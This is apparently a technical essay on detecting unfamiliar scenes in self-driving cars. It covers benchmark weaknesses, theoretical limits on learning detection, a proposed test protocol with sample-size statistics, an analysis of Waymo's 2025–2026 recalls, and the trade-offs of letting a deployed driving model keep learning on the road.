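Distance is not the best score for every purpose. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies, Zhao and colleagues list an FPR95 of 86.99% for Mahalanobis distance, worse than the 72.02% for softmax confidence. Fog should be easy to detect by distance because it changes the features of the entire image, whereas a strange animal changes only part of the image and may share many features with familiar objects.

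The two kinds of test also differ in what counts as a correct alarm. In the weather comparison, a detector should flag an altered image even if the car could drive safely through that weather, but in the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle test, flagging an odd-looking but drivable patch of road is an error. Engineers therefore have to decide what the alarm is for before they choose a benchmark.

Camera faults can affect the detector as well as the driving model. Researchers simulated degraded image sensors, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur in experiments published in 2024, and found weaknesses in every detector they tested. Even changes to single pixels, which sensor ageing can cause, sometimes altered performance noticeably. A test with new, clean cameras is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work in a fleet that has been on the road for years.

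Bad camera data need not ruin a detector that also uses lidar. Zhang and colleagues let camera data change each lidar feature by at most 10% of the feature's size. When they blacked out, overexposed or swapped the camera images, average precision stayed at least 6 percentage points above that of an older lidar-only detector. Most of that margin didn't depend on the cameras, since a version of their system trained without images was already 5.5 points ahead of the older detector.

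### Why high scores may not carry over to the road

The clearest evidence comes from testing the same detectors in new places. Delić and colleagues ran detectors trained on Cityscapes on ISSU, a newer benchmark with about 2,100 test images, a fifth of them in low light. UNO's FPR95 for obstacles rose from about 0.2% on SegmentMeIfYouCan to over 90% on both parts of ISSU. Training UNO on ISSU's own images reduced it to 1.2% on one part but left it at 92.3% on the other. SAFe's FPR95 was only 1.7% and 4.8% on the two parts after training on Cityscapes alone. A detector can therefore work well in new places, but results on the older benchmark did little to show which one would.

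Artificial outliers are another concern. Fishyscapes Static contains pasted-in test objects, much like those developers use for outlier training, so a detector might learn to recognize the pasting. LARAD's FPR95 is 0.04% on Fishyscapes Static and 11.58% on the real obstacles of Fishyscapes LostAndFound. This is consistent with the concern, although Mu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the small size of the real obstacles. *OoDDINO* (2025) is a counterexample, with an FPR95 of 0.27% on the pasted objects and 0.06% on the real ones.

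Many recent detectors also rely on networks pretrained on huge photo collections. A kangaroo may be missing from Cityscapes but common in those collections, and some of the benchmark images came from the web. In one comparison by Delić and colleagues, a network pretrained on labelled photographs gave an FPR95 of 36.6%, and one pretrained by a newer method that needs no labels gave 3.4%. The advantage is real because the car would use the same pretrained network. But the score is little evidence of how well the detector handles objects that are missing from the pretraining data too. Developers who can't inspect those data should at least test with purpose-made objects, such as oddly shaped cargo.

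A car has to use a threshold chosen in advance, but researchers calculate FPR95 by choosing the threshold after seeing which test pixels are unfamiliar. Shoeb and colleagues object that SegmentMeIfYouCan also uses the correct labels to choose the best threshold for its object-level scores. For some detectors, a small change in the threshold greatly changes the results. Developers can also use test data to choose other settings in a system. For example, Zhang and colleagues adopted a 10% limit, which was the best of those they tried on the evaluation scans, so their final score may be slightly optimistic.

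Benchmarks also score images one at a time. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) argues for using video, because an unfamiliar object in one frame will probably appear in the next. Combining several weak detections across frames could make the object easier to detect. A car also needs to detect objects early enough to stop. Zhang and colleagues scored only points within 50 metres, but a car at 44 mph needs about 67 metres to stop with moderate braking.

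Finally, most of these scores measure how well a detector recognizes unfamiliar scenes, but a car needs warning of failure. Suppose a test contains 100 unfamiliar scenes, of which the car would mishandle 20. A detector that flags 95 of the 100 could still miss a quarter of the failures, if all five it misses are among those 20. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how detections affect planning.

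### What training on familiar data cannot guarantee

Better benchmarks would not remove every limit. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied algorithms that learn only from labelled familiar data. Let S be a training set of n familiar examples, A(S) the detector that the algorithm produces, and R_D its average error on a mixture D of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if, for every mixture under consideration,

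E[R_D(A(S))] − min_h R_D(h) ≤ ε(n),

where h ranges over all the detectors the algorithm could produce, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. In other words, enough familiar data must bring the detector close to the best one available, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be.

The first impossibility result applies to algorithms that must work for every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, including mixtures in which the two overlap. For example, a grey shape in a camera image may be a wet patch, which is familiar, or a sheet of metal, which is not. In one city it is nearly always a wet patch, and in another it is nearly always metal. If the familiar training data are the same in both cities, the algorithm produces the same detector for both, and that detector must do badly in one of them, however many images of wet patches it was trained on.

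Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for networks of fixed size when the number of possible inputs is infinite. Such a network can't perfectly separate every possible set of familiar data from all other inputs, so it has to make mistakes somewhere. Where mistakes do least harm depends on the unfamiliar data, which the algorithm isn't trained on.

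They also prove that detection is learnable under some conditions. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, a flexible enough model can succeed. An algorithm could memorize the familiar inputs and flag everything else. It would never miss an unfamiliar input, and a short calculation shows that its expected false-alarm rate would be at most N/(en), where N is the number of possible inputs, n is the number of training inputs, and e is about 2.718. This doesn't help in practice, because there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of even 10 by 10 pixels, and bringing the limit down to 1% would take more than 10³¹ training images.

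A more useful positive result applies when the number of familiar distributions is limited. Detection is then learnable if, for each distribution, one detector can come close to the best possible performance against all the unfamiliar data under consideration. The theorems therefore leave open the possibility of a good detector for debris, animals and snow, even though they rule out one that is guaranteed to work for everything. Extra information can also help. For example, lidar might remove the overlap by distinguishing the metal sheet from the wet patch.

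### A test protocol

Since no detector can be guaranteed against every shift, a developer should state which shifts the test covers and how much evidence there is for each. A reasonable protocol is:

1. Fix the driving model, the detector, the threshold, the response and the pass marks before the final test.
2. Hold out whole types of shift. If the engineers tuned the detector on debris and fog, they should test it on animals, towed vehicles and snow. New photographs of the same debris are not enough.
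3. Run the driving model without the detector, and label each scene in which its plan would cause a collision, break a traffic rule or leave the safe part of the road. Report how many of these failures the detector misses.
4. Measure the time from when the problem first becomes visible to the alarm, and count an alarm as a miss if it comes too late for the response to work.
5. Let the car drive the same scenarios with and without the detector, first in simulation and then on a closed track. Count collisions, dangerous stops and journeys it fails to finish.
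6. Run the complete system on many hours of ordinary driving, and report false alarms per hour for each type of road and weather.
7. Repeat the main tests with dirty, blurred and ageing cameras.
8. Give a confidence interval for every rate.

Step 4 can change the result considerably. At 44 mph, hard braking takes about 29 metres. If the software needs 0.3 seconds to process an alarm and apply the brakes, the car travels another 6 metres first, so the alarm must come at least 35 metres before the obstacle. An alarm at 25 metres would count as a success in a single-frame test, but the car would hit the obstacle at about 26 mph.

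Step 5 is necessary because recorded images can't show how the car's response changes what happens next. A car that slows down gets more time to examine an obstacle but may also surprise the driver behind. Comparing runs with and without the detector also shows whether its needless stops cause more harm than its correct alarms prevent.

For step 8, engineers shouldn't treat neighbouring frames as separate evidence. Zhang and colleagues avoided this when they measured what camera images added to their lidar detector. They calculated the gain in average precision for each of 19 driving sequences, then repeatedly resampled whole sequences to see how much the mean gain varied. The mean gain was 3.07 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.81 to 4.48. Pooling the lidar points from all sequences gave a larger gain of 5.65 percentage points, partly because long sequences count for more in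 a pooled score.

### How many test cases are enough

The calculation that gave 59 cases for a 5% miss rate also works for other test sizes. If a detector catches all the unfamiliar scenes in 100 independent trials, setting (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ equal to 5% gives a miss rate of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

A detector that misses 3% of unfamiliar scenes would pass a test of 100 such scenes without a miss about one time in twenty. After a test without a miss, the developer can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 3%. For larger tests without a miss, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenes tested.

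| Independent trials | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limit applies to the mix of scenes in the test. If the 100 trials cover ten types of shift with ten trials each, a detector that catches all 100 could still have a miss rate as high as about 26% for any one type. The test gives no limit for a type it leaves out.

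Obstacles from similar scenes also provide less evidence than the same number of independent obstacles. LostAndFound-NoKnown has 1,709 obstacles from only 12 scenes, an average of about 142 per scene. If results within a scene have a correlation of 0.1, a standard formula divides the sample size by 1 + 141 × 0.1, or about 15. The 1,709 obstacles then provide about as much evidence as 113 independent ones, and a detector that found them all could still have a miss rate of up to 2.6%, rather than 0.18%. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but developers can estimate the actual value from their own tests.

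The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If they occur independently and a car drives for T hours without one, their rate is below about 3/T per hour, at 95% confidence. To show that a car has fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours, developers would need about 300 hours of ordinary driving without any, or about 474 hours in total if one occurs.

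## What incidents in driverless fleets show about detection

Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Baidu don't appear to publish how often their cars fail to notice scenes they can't handle (the miss rate) or how often they flag scenes they can handle (the false-alarm rate). Driverless taxis cover far more road than any test set, so the companies' logs should reveal the miss rate, but outsiders have to rely on recall reports, news of incidents and crash statistics.

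### What the operators disclose

The companies explain how a car gets help in more detail than how it detects that it needs help. Zoox has described a remote service called TeleGuidance, similar to Waymo's, and Baidu has described one in which people can drive a car remotely. These descriptions don't show how often a car failed to request help when it should have. Tesla, Waymo and Zoox were among the seven companies that refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their cars request help. Even that number would not be a false-alarm rate, because some requests are necessary.

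Manufacturers' recall reports, published by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), give more detail. Two of Waymo's reports from 2026 show that its software can act on uncertain detections. It can detect water that may be too deep to cross, and since June it has slowed the car when it detects a possible freeway construction zone. These detectors cover hazards that engineers have named in advance, not unfamiliar scenes in general. Waymo doesn't state how certain a detection must be before the software acts or how often the software is wrong, and it left the field for the cause of the defect blank in both reports.

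### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026). The first recall over closed lanes came seven months later. Waymo describes 13 incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

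Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned construction.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. The next recall report, 26E-086, lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

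California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar it from the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

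Waymo then paused freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo filed the recall on 19 November and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. At the end of November, it was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy while it worked on a final one.

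The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the three entries on Highway 101 to 5 November, before the software change, but the recall report lists three on 9 November, after the change. These reports may describe two groups of three cars, or one group with a wrong date. If there were two groups, the DMV's main example concerns software that Waymo had already replaced. Either way, the entries on 9 November show that the change did not fix the fault.

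The incidents on 9 November don't show whether the update helped. Eight incidents in the 37 days before the update is about 0.65 every three days. The three cars on 9 November may have met the same closure, so we can count them as one event. At the old rate, the chance of at least one event in three days is 1 − e^(−0.65), or about 48%. One event is therefore about as likely if the update did nothing as if it cut the rate somewhat.

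### How many cars the recalls cover

The number of vehicles differs between reports mainly because Waymo filed several recalls and its fleet was growing.

| Recall | Vehicles | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|
| Floodwater, April 2026 decision | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generation, capable of driverless operation |
| Construction zones, June 2026 decision | 3,871 | Fifth generation, capable of driverless freeway operation |
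| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation |

The last figure comes from CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871 for November, but that is the June figure, probably repeated by mistake. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The 617 extra vehicles in November would include sixth-generation cars and any fifth-generation ones that Waymo had added since May.

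All three figures count cars that ran the affected software, whether or not they made the mistake. The November recall was based on 11 reported incidents.

### Recognition, planning or detection

A closed lane is a familiar scene. TNW calls construction zones a daily feature of American freeways and argues that a service that can't reliably detect them was not ready for freeways. Waymo's training data almost certainly contained cones and closure signs, so a detector that flags only unfamiliar scenes might not have raised an alarm.

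The filings support two other explanations. Waymo states that the Phoenix cars did not recognize the ramp closure signs. For the Bay Area cars, it blames wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognize the construction zone. A car with wrong priorities might recognize the cones and still drive between them to avoid something else, such as a slow truck. That would be a planning error, which a better camera network would not correct. The June software changed both recognition and priorities, so we can't tell from the fix which fault mattered more.

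The wording for November, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, is similar and covers both recognition and planning. Wilkins attributes the phrase to the DMV but links to the recall report, which is probably its source.

It is unclear whether the software detected that something was wrong. Waymo did not say in its June account whether any of the 13 cars raised an alarm or requested help before entering, and the published descriptions of the November incidents don't include this information either. The June remedy included more remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone, which suggests that help after entry had been too limited, but not that the cars had failed to request it.

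Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days, presumably because cars with the same software met the same closures. They are therefore much weaker evidence about closures in general than 12 independent failures would be. But if someone notices the first car entering a closed lane in time, a barrier on the map can keep the rest of the fleet out.

The incident on Highway 280 is a better example of an unfamiliar scene. In a traffic break, a police car zigzags across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back the traffic behind it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being confused by his first traffic break but staying behind the police car, whereas the Waymo tried to drive past. Such a scene contains only ordinary vehicles moving in strange ways. A monitor that accumulates prediction errors might have raised an alarm, because most forecasts should be wrong about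 a car that keeps crossing the whole freeway.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for junctions where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The article doesn't give the cause. The car had evidently recognized the officer, but it may have dropped the instruction when the officer disappeared from view, much as Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

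### Floodwater and school buses

A clearer case occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water was too deep to cross, so the detection was correct but slowing down was not enough.

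Waymo describes the defect as affecting "higher speed roadways" but gives no cause. One possible explanation for the weak response is that stopping is more dangerous on fast roads. In the earlier example of choosing a threshold, a car should stop if the probability of trouble is above 9%. If fast traffic behind the car triples the harm of a needless stop, the threshold rises to 23%, and the car drives on at probabilities that would have stopped it on a quiet street. But deep water is also more dangerous at speed, so the harm that a stop prevents should rise too. An engineer who adjusted only for the traffic would produce this kind of defect.

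On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, with weather limits and map changes. These restrictions don't require a car to judge water depth, and they resemble the later decision to keep cars off freeways. NHTSA required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

Waymo's cars made a similar error with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. The cars responded to the bus at first, so a detector for unfamiliar objects would probably not have helped. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall remedy had failed, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo had installed it.

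### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights during the power cut of 20 December 2025. The cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent first, which led to the backlog described earlier.

The cars' caution caused the trouble here. Each request for confirmation may have been sensible for a single car, but hundreds of cars sent them in the same few hours. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with fewer confirmations. This should reduce the queue, but it could also lead to more wrong decisions if some of the requests were preventing errors. We can't tell how many requests were needed without knowing what the cars would have done on their own.

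The cases therefore call for different remedies.

| Case | Did the software notice the problem? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | Waymo states that the cars did not recognize the signs | Recognition |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area, May | Unclear | Recognition, priorities or both |
| Floodwater | Yes | The car slowed but didn't stop |
| School buses | Yes, at first | The car drove on too early |
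| Power cut | Yes | Too many cars needed an answer at once |

A more sensitive detector might have helped in the first two incidents. It would have made no difference to the car in the floodwater, which had already detected the hazard, and it could have made the power-cut incident worse by generating more requests.

### Low crash rates and rare scenes

In June 2026, Waymo claimed that over more than 170 million miles its cars had about 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, according to TNW. By the autumn, it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to CarScoops. These figures matter more to someone deciding whether to ride in a Waymo than 11 closed-lane incidents without a collision.

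But they are compatible with poor handling of rare scenes. The expected number of crashes per mile is

Σ f × m × c,

where the sum runs over types of scene, f is how often a type occurs per mile, m is the probability that the car mishandles it, and c is the probability that the mistake causes a crash. A type of scene with a high m adds little to the total if f or c is small.

Suppose human drivers would have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet has one in ordinary driving over the same distance. The fleet also meets a closed lane once every 100,000 miles, or 1,000 times in all. It wrongly enters 10% of them, or 100, and one of those entries leads to a serious crash. The fleet then has two serious crashes in total, 90% fewer than human drivers would have. An outsider who looked only at the crash rate would see an excellent record and would not learn that the cars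 enter one closed lane in ten.

The same fleet, with the same software, would have many more serious crashes on roads with more construction. With a closed lane every 10,000 miles, entering closed lanes would cause ten serious crashes instead of one. The total would be 11, only 45% fewer than human drivers would have. A crash rate measured mostly on city streets is therefore limited evidence about freeways.

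Eleven entries without a collision are also too few to show that entering a closed lane is harmless. If the entries were independent, the probability of a collision per entry could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or about 24%, at 95% confidence. They probably weren't independent, so the true limit is higher. The danger also depends on who is in the lane, and construction crews will sometimes be working there.

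### Why incident reports can't give a miss rate

A detector's miss rate, when its job is to predict failure, is

M / (M + A).

Of the scenes that the driving model would mishandle, the detector misses M and flags A. If an alarm makes the car stop in time, the scene counts towards A but usually leaves no public trace, so incident reports omit most of the detector's successes.

Suppose that none of the 11 cars that entered closed lanes in the autumn raised an alarm. The public record would be the same whether alarms had kept cars out of another 989 closed lanes, which would make the miss rate 1.1%, or only another 11, which would make it 50%.

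M can't be worked out from the incidents either. Some, like the floodwater case, belong in A because the software detected the hazard and then responded badly. The usual crash records don't distinguish these from incidents that belong in M. For example, the *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) covers a collision on an Arizona freeway between a passenger car and a Waymo car that was changing lanes. It has fields for the weather, injuries, towing, airbags and whether the Waymo car was within its operational design domain (it was), but none of these shows whether the software raised an alarm. Other incidents may be missing from the records because a car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing doesn't need a crash report.

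An incident also has to be noticed before it can be reported. Waymo's own monitoring found the first school-bus event, and the company knew of 12 citations by the time of that recall. People are likely to see a car pass a school bus, but there may be no one to see a car cross an empty construction zone at night. Reported incidents can therefore increase because the cars drive worse, drive more or are watched more closely.

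False alarms are even harder for outsiders to count. A needless stop may appear in the news if it blocks an ambulance, but a car that slows for a harmless puddle will not. To calculate a false-alarm rate, an outsider would need to know how many ordinary scenes the fleet encountered and how many of those triggered an alarm.

An operator could estimate the miss rate for closed lanes from its own logs. It could take lists of planned closures from the road authorities, find every occasion when a car approached one, and check whether the software raised an alarm. It could then replay those approaches in simulation with the detector switched off to find out which cars would have entered the closed lanes without the alarm. The estimate would cover only planned closures, so it would leave out unplanned events such as police traffic breaks.

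## Deciding whether a deployed model may learn while it drives

When a fleet's driving model mishandles a type of scene, the developer can retrain it at headquarters or let the cars update it on the road. The options below are ordered by how much the model changes on the road, from least to most.

### From a frozen model to reinforcement learning

A frozen model involves the least change. Scheduled offline retraining adds regular releases, but the model still doesn't change during a drive. Hodge and colleagues recommend preparing an update strategy before deployment. The strategy should state what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause.

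A car can also adjust a few quantities and leave the rest of the model alone. In calibration, for example, the software divides the logits by a number T before applying softmax. With logits of 2 and 0, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the top probability from 88% to 73%. The most probable class stays the same, but the car may respond differently if its planner or alarm uses the probability.

Normalisation statistics are another example. Many networks rescale each feature by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature averages 50 in clear weather, with a standard deviation of 20, but averages 80 in fog. The later layers then receive values around 1.5 instead of around 0. Updating the average from recent frames can correct this. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes methods that do so, but warns that some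 need large batches of images, which is unrealistic in deployment. A car's recent frames also look alike, so if the car is stuck behind a white lorry, the updated average might fit the lorry too closely.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the scale and shift a network applies after normalisation, which make up about 0.11% of a driving model's parameters. Each update takes about 20 milliseconds and is meant to make the perception outputs more decisive and bring the model's earlier prediction of the car's position closer to where the car actually went. Under severe fog, noise and other corruptions, the method on average recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in the collision rate.

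Those tests used recordings, so the model's plans did not control the car. On the road, a car that follows a bad plan will usually end up where it planned to be, so the comparison may not reveal the mistake. More decisive outputs can also be wrong, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, and they could prevent an alarm that relies on low confidence from going off.

The parameters were also reset after each recorded scene or sample, so the results are weak evidence about a full day's driving. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) studied longer runs with image classifiers in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. A frozen network classified 18.0% of corrupted photographs correctly. An adapting network averaged 27.3% on a run of the usual length, but only 7.9% when the researchers repeated the run 20 times. It learned from the predictions of a reference network, which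 was a moving average of its own past versions, so its errors fed into its later training. When the researchers froze the reference network, accuracy on the repeated run rose to 31.3%.

A larger change is to train the model on what a supervisor did after taking over. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor can be a person, a rule-based controller or a separately trained policy. The supervisor's actions give the model an example of what to do in a scene it could not handle, but the model may generalize badly from it. If the supervisor crosses the centre line to avoid a mattress, the model might later cross it to avoid a shadow. A driverless taxi may also have nobody to copy. Waymo's remote agents, for example, give advice but don't drive.

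Reinforcement learning lets the car try its own actions and makes those that earn more reward more likely. In Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, the model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each control, and the car draws its action at random from that distribution. After each step, the software computes

δ = r + γV(new state) − V(old state),

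where r is the reward just received, V is a second network's estimate of future reward, and γ is a discount on later rewards. If δ is positive, the result was better than expected, and the update makes the recent actions more likely. Lemmel and colleagues tested this in a racing simulation and on a 1:10-scale car following a line, where a steering mistake does little harm. In traffic, a car that learned this way might have to pull into a gap to discover that the gap was too small.

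### Why a fleet should not explore in traffic

Exploration means trying an action that the model doesn't rate as best, to see what happens. The action may injure pedestrians, cyclists or other drivers who never agreed to take part. All driving puts other people at some risk, but exploration adds more risk for the sake of data, much of which developers could collect in simulation or on a closed track with volunteers.

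Even if each car rarely takes an untested action, a fleet can take thousands a day. Suppose a car makes one decision a second, drives ten hours a day, and takes one untested action per 10,000 decisions. It then takes 3.6 untested actions a day. A fleet of 4,000 such cars takes 14,400 a day, out of 144 million decisions. That fleet size is realistic, since CarScoops reported 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recall.

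If one untested action in 1,000 causes a crash, the fleet will have about 14 extra crashes a day. But an engineer who tried the same method on one car for 30 days would have about a 90% chance of seeing no crash.

Deaths are rarer, but the acceptable rate is also much lower. At an average of 25 mph, the fleet covers a million miles a day. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013, which would be about one death every 92 days for this fleet. In 92 days, the cars would take 1.3 million untested actions. If one of those actions killed someone, exploration alone would match the human death rate.

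Developers could restrict exploration to mild actions, such as braking slightly earlier. That would reduce the risk, but it requires knowing in advance which actions are mild, and the model's estimates of this are least reliable in unfamiliar scenes.

### How a parameter change weakens earlier evidence

A model's record of safe driving may not apply after an update. A network uses the same parameters in many scenes, so an update that helps in fog can also change what the car does on a clear day. The detector may also need recalibrating. If it measures distances between the model's features, an update can change those features and make the old threshold wrong.

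Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a car must drive without a death to show that it matches a given death rate, using the same method as for detector tests without a miss. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of driving n miles without one is 0.9999999891ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 275 million. A car therefore needs that many death-free miles to match this rate with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. The fleet of 4,000 would need 275 days, if nobody changed the model during that time. The table gives the limits for model versions that are in use for less time.

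| How long one version drives | Death-free miles | Upper limit on deaths per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, 275 days | 275 million | 1.09 |
| Whole fleet, six weeks | 42 million | 7.1 |
| Whole fleet, one day | 1 million | 300 |
| One car learning separately, one day | 250 | 1.2 million |

The high limits don't mean that the cars are dangerous, only that so few miles prove very little about deaths.

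Evidence about injuries builds up faster because they are more common. With no reported injuries, the fleet could show in about four days that it matched the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles. A real fleet will have some injuries, though, and Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for the injury rate and 11 billion miles for the death rate. This fleet would need about 31 years to drive 11 billion miles, so freezing the model doesn't solve the problem either.

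### How much evidence can carry over

Discarding all the evidence after every change would be too strict. Kalra and Paddock call for simulation, scenario tests and other methods because road driving can't supply enough evidence. Developers can rerun simulations on the new version, test the changed component separately, and keep their evidence about unchanged parts, such as the brakes.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a simple, separately verified safety system might keep the whole car's failure rate roughly constant while the learned parts change. They add that the changing model will make different errors, which the safety system must also be able to handle.

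They then calculate how much an old version's record is worth to a new one. In their example, engineers start with 90% confidence that the first version is 100 times safer than human drivers. After 69 million death-free miles, they can claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The number of death-free miles the second version needs for the same claim depends on how sure they are that it is no worse than the first:

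- If they are certain, it needs none.
- If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million.
- If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is more than twice what the first version needed. The calculation assumes the worst case that fits the engineers' beliefs, and their 80% confidence that the new version is no worse is weaker support than their original confidence in the design. Beyond a certain point, a longer record for the old version makes the new one harder to approve, because it is evidence that the old version was exceptionally safe but not that the new one is.

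But if the old version had driven 100 million miles without a death and the engineers were 99% sure the new one was no worse, the calculation would require no new miles. That 99% may be reasonable if they changed one calibration number within a range they had already tested. It is much harder to justify after a long series of automatic updates. If each update had an independent 1% chance of making the car worse, the probability that none of 100 updates did so would be only about 37%.

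Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, are more pessimistic about learned components. They think supporting a reliability claim with data from earlier versions is probably infeasible, because the models are so hard to explain.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) looks for a way to reuse part of the old evidence rather than all or none of it. In its example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones, if the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The software stays the same, and the paper leaves software changes to future work, so an old scenario might be worth even less after retraining.

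Developers can also limit the danger while they collect new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys in stages as safe operation supports stronger predictions. This is easier if each version stays in use long enough to build a record.

### The case for learning in use

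Freezing a model also exposes people to risks they never accepted. Roads change over a system's life, and retraining and testing take time. Until the next release, every car can repeat the same mistake. A mistake that occurs once every 100,000 miles will occur ten times a day across the 4,000-car fleet, or 420 times in six weeks. Someone injured the 400th time could fairly ask why the model had not been changed after the earlier failures.

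A new release may not fix the fault either, as Waymo's November update for closed lanes showed. Hu and colleagues argue that adding data doesn't necessarily make a model's worst behaviour safer and may introduce new errors. They prefer to learn selectively from the rare scenes in which a supervisor had to take over. Lemmel and colleagues go further and call training a model once and leaving it unchanged "fundamentally inadequate" for changing conditions.

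Learning in use has its clearest advantage when the cars differ, for example when one has a scratched lens and another has worn tyres. A central team cannot practically retrain a model separately for each of 4,000 cars, but each car can measure some of its own peculiarities.

For some faults that the cars share, the operator can block off areas of the map or limit the weather the cars drive in much sooner than it can release a retrained model. But these restrictions reduce the service, and they would help little with a pickup towed backwards, which could appear on any street. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that leaving a critical flaw in place may be riskier than releasing an update that is hard to certify, and they recommend examining both risks.

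### The case for freezing

If the model is frozen, investigators can replay a crash by running the recorded sensor data through the same version. They can see what the model computed and change one input at a time to find the cause. If the model was learning, they also need the parameters it had at the time of the crash. Suppose a model has 100 million parameters and changes 0.11% of them ten times a second. At four bytes per number, saving every change would take about 160 gigabytes per car in a ten-hour day. The car could save its state less often and let investigators recompute the updates, but the recomputed values would have to match the originals exactly.

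A single version is also easier to repair. When engineers find a fault, they know that every car running that version has it, and they can test one correction for all of them. If 4,000 cars learned separately, they could end up with 4,000 different models, and a correction that worked in one might fail in another. Sharing the updates would keep the cars alike, but a bad update from one car would reach the whole fleet.

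For software that chooses where to steer and when to brake, the case for freezing the model seems stronger than the case for letting it learn while driving. A frozen model's faults remain until someone fixes them, but they don't get worse during the day. Operators can often restrict the cars quickly after a mistake, but they have no quick way to test thousands of changing models. Learning while driving is easier to defend for a few quantities that the car can measure.

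### Questions that decide the choice

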